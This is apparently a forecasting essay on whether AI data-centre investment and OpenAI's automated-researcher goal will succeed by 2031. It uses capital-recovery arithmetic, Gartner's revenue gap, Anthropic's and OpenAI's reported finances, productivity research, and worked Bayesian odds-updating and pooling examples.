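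For OpenAI's automated researcher, the company's own tasks are therefore a better starting point than METR's. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October 2026 and has to double 6.2 times to reach a month. It would get there in spring 2029 if it keeps doubling every five months, and in mid-2030 if each doubling takes seven. Both dates are after OpenAI's deadline but before the end of 2031. The 80% horizon was 16 minutes and has to double 9.3 times, which would take until summer 2030 at five months per doubling and until early 2032 at seven. If it keeps growing only as fast as it has over the past seven months, it would reach a month in about 2041.

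## Whether capability becomes revenue and economic growth

AI companies can earn back their money without an automated researcher, but before their chips are out of date, they need to find customers who will pay enough for whatever their systems can do. A forecaster can calculate how much those customers must pay with the formula banks use to set loan repayments.

### The revenue test

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres that last five years, and their investors want a return of 12% a year. The cash margin is what remains of a data centre's revenue after running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff. If the margin M is the same every year, it has to satisfy

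$1 trillion = M/1.12 + M/1.12² + M/1.12³ + M/1.12⁴ + M/1.12⁵

The division by 1.12 for each year of waiting reflects the 12% return investors want. Solving for M gives

M = $1 trillion × 0.12 / (1 − 1.12⁻⁵) ≈ $277 billion a year

About $200 billion of this pays back the original $1 trillion, and $77 billion is the return. Revenue equals the margin divided by the share of revenue left after running costs.

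| Useful life | Cash margin needed per year | Revenue if the margin is 40% | Revenue if it is 60% | Revenue if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $416 billion | $1,041 billion | $694 billion | $520 billion |
| 5 years | $277 billion | $694 billion | $462 billion | $347 billion |
| 8 years | $201 billion | $503 billion | $336 billion | $252 billion |

The useful life is hard to settle because a chip can keep running long after it has stopped earning much. If computing power per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, a three-year-old chip will compete with new ones that do 3.3 times as much work for the same price. Buildings last longer, but Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If the other 20% lasts for twenty years, the margin needed falls only from $277 billion to $249 billion.

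Delay matters more. If customers arrive a year late and the chips still go out of date after five years, only four years of income are left, and the margin needed in each of those years rises to $369 billion.

### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

In October 2026 Gartner (2026) applied a similar test to the whole industry. It estimated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn 12%. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, and doesn't expect them to earn 12% before the end of 2032. IT-Online reports that if spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be exposed by the end of 2030 to impairment, an accounting write-down of assets that won't earn back their recorded value.

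Whether AI investment pays for itself depends on how long the assets last, which revenue counts and whether companies keep spending. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 to 2030, with about $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion over the next four years. If annual spending rises steadily from $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in those four years, and assets start earning the year after companies buy them, owners need about $6.7 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030, assuming a five-year asset life and a 60% margin. With a three-year life they need $8.7 trillion, close to Gartner's figure for required revenue, and with an eight-year life they need $4.9 trillion. They would need only about $3.6 trillion, the amount Gartner expects, if the assets lasted eight years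 and the margin was 80%, but both assumptions are generous.

Hong reports that Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion "by 2030", and that at most 30% of AI revenue will count towards the data centres. The $4.4 trillion makes more sense as revenue in 2030 alone than as a total for the whole period, because 30% of that total would be $1.3 trillion, well short of Gartner's $3.6 trillion. In its May forecast, Gartner (2026) put AI spending outside infrastructure at about $1.16 trillion in 2026. If that spending grows at a constant rate to $4.4 trillion in 2030, it adds up to $12.6 trillion over the five years, and 30% of that is $3.8 trillion, close to Gartner's figure.

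The 30% share looks low for companies that sell AI models. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Gartner's total also includes $586 billion of AI services, much of it presumably consulting, and little of that money reaches a data centre. The share should rise if models become a larger part of the total. At 45%, the same $12.6 trillion would bring owners $5.7 trillion, which would be enough if their assets last eight years but not if they last five.

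Gartner may also be underestimating the total, because its May forecast for AI models already looks too low. It forecast $32.6 billion of spending on them in all of 2026, and Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion by the end of September. The comparison is loose because some of Anthropic's sales probably belong under software in Gartner's categories.

To calculate the growth needed to close the gap, we assume that data-centre owners' AI revenue in 2026 is 30% of the $1.16 trillion, or about $349 billion.

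| Cumulative revenue, 2026–2030 | Growth needed each year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $3.6 trillion (Gartner's forecast) | 37% | $1.2 trillion |
| $4.9 trillion (eight-year life) | 53% | $1.9 trillion |
| $6.7 trillion (five-year life) | 71% | $3.0 trillion |
| $8.5 trillion (Gartner's requirement) | 85% | $4.1 trillion |

The last row is close to impossible if owners keep only 30%, because customers would have to spend $13.6 trillion on AI in 2030, about 12% of today's world GDP.

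Gartner's warning also depends on companies continuing to spend. If they held spending at $1 trillion a year from 2027, they would spend $2 trillion less, but the $6.7 trillion requirement would fall only to $5.8 trillion. Most of the benefit of the cut would come later, because assets bought in 2029 or 2030 would have hardly begun to earn by the end of 2030.

Gartner is probably right that the planned spending won't earn 12% by 2030. The $4.9 trillion gap is less convincing, since a longer asset life and a higher share of revenue would remove most of it.

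The shortfall would affect some owners much sooner than others. Gartner predicts that over 80% of chip-rental companies like CoreWeave, known as "neoclouds", will stop operating independently by 2030. CoreWeave's shares fell by up to 17% on the day of the prediction, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that the company's signed contracts more than cover its debts, though this depends on its customers being able to pay.

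### What Anthropic's accounts add

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | about 71 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
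| July–September | $17.0 billion | about 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

At the start of 2025, Anthropic was spending $2.51 on compute for every dollar it took in, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). The improvement since then is the best evidence that selling frontier AI can be profitable. It is also evidence that companies don't sell every answer at a loss.

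Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter is less serious than it looks, because the company had enough customers to need extra computing capacity. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

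The net loss of $104 billion over nine months has even less to do with the business. Most of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, those notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's contracts are a better reason for concern. Each new reading of the documents has produced a higher count of what it owes for computing. Tully found that seven contracts commit it to $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel, and Parekh counted about $800 billion. The amended filing lists $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

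Much of that is due well after 2030. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion is due in the year from October 2026, about the same as Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace ($68 billion). Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps spending about half its revenue on compute, it will need revenue averaging about $232 billion a year over that period. That requires growth of roughly 50% a year from the third-quarter pace.

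Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so growth of 50% a year allows for a large slowdown. But quarterly growth was down from 144% just before, and it can't keep falling that fast for long if revenue is to grow by 50% a year. Growth of 10% a quarter would come to 46% a year, slightly below that rate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that misjudging the growth rate by a single year could bankrupt the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic has some protection because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November raised about $107 billion, a small portion of which went to its founders.

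Brokers are more confident. Oppenheimer forecasts that Anthropic will have revenue of $275.1 billion and an operating margin above 20% in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. Canaccord expects companies to pay for AI from both their wage and software budgets once AI completes work by itself. If that is right, Gartner's revenue forecast is much too low, because companies spend far more on wages than on software.

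### What the listing says about 2031

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On the fourth day of trading they closed below $83, and by 1 December they were back at $110.76, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). The price rose by about a third within a week, but nobody's information about AI revenue in 2031 changed that much, so a forecaster shouldn't revise much because of the share price.

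The share price can still be used to estimate how much revenue investors need. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion at the first day's close, including shares that employees and lenders can still claim, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). For an investor to earn 12% a year, that value must reach about $3.2 trillion by late 2031. Assuming the market then values the company at 25 times its yearly profit, and profit is 20% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $635 billion a year, over nine times the third-quarter pace. If revenue grew fivefold instead, the company could cover its costs, but investors who bought that day would earn less than 12% a year under the same assumptions.

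### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is privately held, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and investor presentations. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025, based on audited documents that Zitron says the Financial Times verified. The figures for 2026 are unaudited.

OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. The loss is an adjusted figure, so it leaves out some costs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) notes that it follows from the margins the Wall Street Journal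 reported.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that the fees Anthropic pays its partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, about 17% of its revenue. Subtracting 17% from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would leave about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

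OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, also needs care. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that the company gave a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The Paypers, citing a Reuters source, gives $50 billion as the current rate and $70 billion as a projection for the end of the year, so the earlier figure may have been a forecast reported as the current rate. If revenue grew steadily by 50% a quarter and came to $10 billion in the quarter ending in September, that month's revenue was about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion a year, which is consistent with a current rate of $50 billion but not $70 billion.

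At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year. The test requires $462 billion a year for every trillion dollars of five-year assets at a 60% margin, and companies will spend close to a trillion in 2026 alone. Even if all of Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue went to data-centre owners, it would cover less than a quarter of the $462 billion. The large cloud companies also earn revenue from their own AI services. Two more years of doubling would bring Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue to $432 billion, and sceptics and optimists about revenue mostly disagree about whether those two doublings will happen.

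### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of this revenue comes from circular deals, in which a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the AI company has $10 billion of new equipment, but nobody outside the deal has paid for anything yet. If outside customers come later, the chipmaker has made a normal investment. If they don't, it has partly funded its own sales, which will fall when it stops investing.

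Anthropic's prospectus describes the big cloud companies as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add $15 billion, and that Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. It also reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Even with the possible additions, the investments would cover at most 30% of the spending with Amazon and 38% of the spending with Google. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

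Suppliers also take on risk through debt. In a deal called Big Sky, a company created for the deal borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most of that debt and has announced another deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose a customer and have to repay the lenders at the same time. In November, Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and four other suppliers also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

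These stakes also affect the suppliers' accounts. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain from the higher value of its stake in Anthropic. Such gains can make AI investment look profitable before the data centres have earned much, and they reverse if the valuation falls.

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and Anthropic has thousands of paying customers with no connection to its investors. The main risk for a forecaster is counting the same money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays Amazon 58 cents of it, the two companies report a total of $1.58 in revenue, although the bank spent only $1. The revenue test should count what final customers pay and exclude purchases that an AI company makes with its investors' money.

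### More use, little extra profit

So far, final customers' use of AI is growing much faster than its measured benefits.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in the Census Bureau's business survey, according to figures from the Minneapolis Fed and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. The 5.1% that The Economist reported in 2024 isn't comparable, because the Bureau has since widened its question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. If the share keeps rising at that rate, six points a year, a little over half of firms will use AI by the end of 2031.

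This measure counts a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents, so revenue can grow much faster than adoption. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, and around 250 of them now spend at least $10 million a year. But the company depends heavily on its top five customers, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue.

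McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. That is disappointing, though a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 5% would be counted the same way in both years. Competition could also hide real savings. If every insurer processes claims more cheaply and lowers its prices to match, customers benefit but insurers' profits don't rise.

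Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Releases can rise less than coding activity because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. For example, if coding is 36% of that work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while review, testing and planning take as long as before, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was. The same staff can then release about 30% more. To increase releases further, companies have to speed up review, testing and planning.

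The download data are more worrying for revenue goals, since people don't have 30% more time to use new software. But companies write much of their software for internal use, and these data would miss any gains there.

### Electrification and the J-curve

Economists who expect larger gains from AI later often cite electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly electricity changed American factories. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly. David linked about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

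Factories had relied on one steam engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still worked.

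A company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every approval step unchanged is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. AI should still spread faster than electricity did, because companies already have computers and internet connections and can reorganise an office without rebuilding it. Roughly forty years passed between Edison's power station and the productivity boom. If AI takes a quarter as long, counting from 2022, the gains would become large around 2032, just after this forecast ends. However, we can't tell from one historical case whether a quarter is the right fraction.

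*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains why productivity statistics can get worse before they improve. Suppose a firm's staff produce 100 units a year, then spend a tenth of their time redesigning the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is a valuable investment, but the statistics don't record it as one. Later the same staff produce 115 units, and measured productivity jumps with no recorded investment to explain it. The paper calculated that adjusting for such hidden investment in the case of computers and software raised the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official measure.

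The bottom of a productivity J-curve looks the same as a failed technology. Someone who uses the J-curve theory to explain weak results in 2026 should therefore also say what would count against it. For example, if the theory is right, companies that reorganised their work early should be clearly more productive by 2029 than similar companies that only bought AI subscriptions.

### How much growth?

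Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of more than twenty.

| Estimate | Effect on productivity | Equivalent over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | At most 0.66% in total over ten years | about 0.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024), *AI and Growth* | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, from comparison with past technologies | about 4–7% |
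| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points a year for ten years, once adoption is widespread | about 8% |

Acemoglu estimates that companies will profitably hand 4.6% of the economy's tasks to AI within ten years, and that this will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4% on average. He multiplies the two figures to get a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over the decade. If the share were 20% and the saving 30%, the same method would give 6%, so most of the disagreement about the size of the gain is about these two inputs.

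Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low, because he based it on research about what early language models and computer vision could do, and models have since progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a day or more. But the coding study is a reason not to simply raise both numbers, since a large saving on one task produced a much smaller increase in finished software. Goldman's estimate is hard to apply to a 2031 forecast for a different reason. Its ten-year period starts when adoption is widespread, and that period may barely have begun, since 22% of American firms use AI.

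Erdil and Besiroglu give a far higher estimate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), arguing that economies could grow by around 30% a year if AI could replace human workers in nearly all tasks. They argue that a country could then add workers as fast as it could build machines, and those workers would help build more machines. Critics reply that physical work, regulation and the tasks that only people can do would slow everything else down. Growth that fast is very unlikely before the end of 2031, even if AI research speeds up a lot, because grid connections take up to seven years.

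An effect of 0.3 points a year would also be hard to see, because productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. A forecaster testing these estimates should compare averages over several years and adjust for data-centre construction.

### How users can gain while investors lose

The price of computing determines how much of any gain goes to users and how much to data centre owners. Suppose a task costs a company $100 in staff time. An AI data centre can do it for $40, of which $10 is running costs and $30 pays for the chips and the investors' return. If computing is scarce, the data centre might charge $60. The company then saves $40, and the owner earns $20 more than it needs to cover its costs and the investors' return.

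Suppose companies have built too many data centres. Owners would rather accept any price above $10 than leave their chips idle, so they undercut each other until the price falls to, say, $20. The customer then saves $80, twice as much as before, while the owner has $10 left after running costs towards the $30 it needs. The technology is as capable as it was when the price was $60, but investors are losing money because there is too much capacity. Passengers on Britain's railways and users of the 1990s fibre networks benefited from low prices in a similar way.

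Prices are already falling, though there is no glut so far. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts are possible, according to The Paypers. The company says usage rose as a result. Revenue rises after a price cut only if the growth in usage more than offsets it, so if a price halves, usage has to more than double.

Bankruptcy can lower prices further. If a failed owner's data centres cost $1 trillion and a buyer gets them for $300 billion, the buyer needs a cash margin of only $83 billion a year instead of $277 billion, assuming the chips still have five years left. Customers would keep the service and pay less for it. But nobody will replace those chips when they wear out unless the price covers their full cost, so low prices that depend on a glut may end within several years unless new chips are much cheaper by then.

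## Combining the evidence into a probability and revising it

The evidence on inputs, capability and revenue is mixed. OpenAI's partners are building several very large sites, but OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue. To combine this evidence into one probability, a forecaster can start from a base rate and raise or lower it by a stated factor for each piece of evidence. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then see which factor they would change.

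### Odds and likelihood ratios

The factors apply to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% means odds of 1, 60% means 1.5 and 75% means 3. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates how likely it would be if the company is going to reach its goal, and how likely it would be if the company is going to miss. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

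new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. That raises the odds from 1 to 1.86, which makes sense for someone who thinks the new evidence was 1.86 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. The news around that time included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude. The proof passed a series of independent technical checks, but several other results from the same weeks had not yet been independently checked.

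Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 should barely change the probability, however impressive it sounds. Companies announce the campuses they later cancel as confidently as the ones they finish, so the confidence of an announcement has a ratio of about 1.

### Three goals, a sceptic and an optimist

The method is easiest to follow with three questions that all close on 31 December 2031:

- **Build-out:** Data centres built for OpenAI in the United States are running with at least 10 gigawatts of facility power, by Epoch AI's estimate.
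- **Researcher:** OpenAI has a system that passes the independent test of 40 month-long projects described earlier, with the deadline moved from March 2028 to the end of 2031.
- **Return:** By an independent analyst's estimate, data-centre owners' AI revenue through 2030 covers their running costs, repays the assets over five years and earns 12% a year.

Every probability and ratio in the worked examples is illustrative. An imaginary sceptic and an imaginary optimist look at the same facts and choose different inputs.

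For the build-out, the sceptic starts at 50%, the share of programmes that reached their goals, on time or late, when Manhattan and Apollo are left out. The optimist includes those two and starts at 60%. Both then consider the seven Stargate sites, which have about 9.6 gigawatts planned and would mostly be finished in late 2030 even if the remaining wait doubled. The optimist thinks 75% of successful build-outs would look this advanced five years before the deadline, but only 30% of failures would, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The sceptic accepts the 75% but thinks 60% of failures would look this advanced, which gives a ratio of 1.25.

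Better models give OpenAI a reason to keep buying computing power. The optimist gives this a ratio of 1.2, while the sceptic gives it no weight and uses 1. For revenue, the sceptic uses 0.4 because OpenAI's third-quarter loss was larger than its sales. The optimist uses 1, thinking that the company's fast sales growth offsets the loss. The sceptic's odds are 1 × 1.25 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.5, or 33%, and the optimist's are 1.5 × 2.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 4.5, or 82%.

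| Step | Build-out, sceptic | Build-out, optimist | Researcher, sceptic | Researcher, optimist | Return, sceptic | Return, optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 (50%) | 1.5 (60%) | 0.4 (29%) | 1 (50%) | 0.25 (20%) | 0.5 (33%) |
| Inputs | × 1.25 | × 2.5 | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Capability | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 5 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| Revenue | × 0.4 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.3 | × 1 |
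| Resulting odds | 0.5 (33%) | 4.5 (82%) | 0.48 (32%) | 6 (86%) | 0.05 (5%) | 0.75 (43%) |
| Chance of an independent test | – | – | 50% | 75% | – | – |
| Probability of "yes" | 33% | 82% | 16% | 64% | 5% | 43% |

In forecasting the researcher, the sceptic and the optimist disagree most about capability. The optimist relies on the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks, which would reach a month in 2029 or 2030 if it kept growing at about its recent pace. The sceptic points to the 80% horizon, which hardly grew, and to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish repeats that conclusion in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The chance of a test is an ordinary probability, so the forecaster multiplies it by the probability of a good enough system,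 not by the odds.

The starting odds for the return come from the investment booms, with and without the British railway boom of the 1830s. The sceptic lowers them because higher component prices leave owners more to earn back and AI revenue would have to grow by about 71% a year, while Gartner expects 37%. The optimist answers that the leading AI companies have recently grown much faster than either rate.

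Because the odds are multiplied, the input with the largest gap between the two columns changes the result most. For both the build-out and the return, this is revenue. If the sceptic accepted the optimist's ratio for revenue, the sceptic's probability would rise from 33% to 56% for the build-out and from 5% to 15% for the return. For the researcher, accepting the optimist's ratio for capability would raise the sceptic's probability from 16% to 31%. The optimist's probability is more sensitive to testing, and falls from 64% to 43% if the chance of an independent test is only 50%.

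### Pooling two forecasts

A reader who trusts both forecasters equally can combine their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. For the build-out, the pooled odds are √(0.5 × 4.5) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The same method gives 37% for the researcher and 17% for the return. Without the testing requirement, the pooled probability that OpenAI has a good enough system by the end of 2031 is 63%.

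A simple average would give 24% for the return instead of 17%. One advantage of the geometric mean is that new evidence that doubles both forecasters' odds also doubles the pooled odds. With a simple average of their probabilities, the result depends on whether they pool before or after updating.

The geometric mean also lets extreme forecasts strongly affect the result. Pooling 50% with 0.1% gives 3%, so it matters whether events that the second forecaster puts at 0.1% really happen only about once in a thousand times. Giving the sceptic a weight of two-thirds means raising the sceptic's odds to the power 2/3 and the optimist's to the power 1/3, then multiplying the two. The pooled probability of the build-out is then about 51%.

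### Checking the answer with a chain of steps

A forecaster can split the same goals into steps that all have to happen. The probability of reaching a goal is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second if the first happens, and so on.

| Goal | Steps (illustrative) | Result | Pooled odds gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-out | OpenAI can keep paying (75%); its partners then finish 10 gigawatts in time (75%) | 56% | 60% |
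| Researcher | No pause or funding crisis stops the work for long (85%); a system is then good enough (70%); an outsider then tests it (60%) | 36% | 37% |
| Return | Revenue grows fast enough (25%); running costs then leave a sufficient margin (65%) | 16% | 17% |

A large difference would mean that one of the calculations is wrong or leaves something out. Close agreement is reassuring only if the forecaster chose the second set of numbers without aiming for the first answer. In August 2026, three methods gave the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, similar dates for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the group concedes that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

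#### Steps that rise and fall together

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is wrong if the forecaster uses each step's overall probability rather than its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an investment earns a return only if customers buy enough, prices hold up and lenders keep lending, and each has a 60% chance. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

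Suppose a goal requires three steps that all depend on demand for AI. If demand is strong, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is weak, each has a 30% chance. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, each step has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying those chances as if the steps were independent gives 22%, but the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³, or 38%. A sceptic who lists ten conditions and multiplies their chances in this way can make almost any goal look hopeless.

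The same error can arise when combining the three goals. Multiplying their probabilities of 60%, 37% and 17% gives a 4% chance that all of them succeed. The goals probably tend to succeed together, so the true figure should be higher, though it can't exceed 17%, the probability of the least likely goal.

#### One fact counted twice

In November 2026, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic's faster progress, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates and named that report as the biggest reason. Commentators then cited both the report and the revised forecasts.

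A forecaster who starts at 50% and gives METR's report a likelihood ratio of 2 moves to 67%. Treating the AI Futures Project's forecast as separate evidence, also with a ratio of 2, would raise that to 80%, and doing the same with one commentator's reaction would raise it to 89%. In those last two updates, the forecaster would mostly be counting METR's report again. The AI Futures Project's forecast deserves some weight for its modelling, but much less than an independent finding would.

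The same mistake can go unnoticed in the table of odds. Time horizons have grown partly because computing power has increased, so a forecaster who has already counted chips under inputs should ask how much evidence the longer horizons add beyond the chips.

### What other forecasters say

Published forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to the next century, and most concern different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's November view. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a panel the institute surveyed that spring. The Metaculus website collects forecasts from thousands of people. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Anthropic's prediction dates from 2025, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*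 is an attempt to make it testable.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
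| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 if so | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 | None stated |
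| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) | It can safeguard the system |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated |

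None of these forecasts can be pooled directly with the 37% for the automated researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2031 must be lower. Yet the same experts could consistently give the automated researcher a much higher probability, because a system can carry out machine-learning projects without outperforming lawyers, accountants and editors at their jobs.

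The companies gave no probabilities for their dates. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true and wishes it were more precise and had intermediate steps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that what AI company leaders promised within six months mostly took six to 18 months. Altman named OpenAI's date, March 2028, about 29 months ahead. If OpenAI also takes one to three times as long as promised, it would reach its goal between March 2028 and early 2033, and December 2031 falls in the later part of that range. Todd's finding covers only the past 18 months, though, and longer promises may slip more.

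#### Does a definition or a fact divide them?

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. That adds up to about 66% by the end of 2031, compared with under 20% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The samples differ, but much of this gap must come from the definitions, since Cybernews required only "a wide range" of tasks and the Institute required nearly all tasks in every office job.

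Wording alone can matter just as much. When AI Impacts asked when every task would be fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2047. When it asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. Some forecasts can't be compared at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, although it grades its other predictions each year against all their conditions.

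The quickest way to find a factual disagreement is to ask everyone about the same measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. In May 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80% success. If that length doubles every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours by early 2027. The three groups therefore disagree about the facts, and all of their median dates are probably too late.

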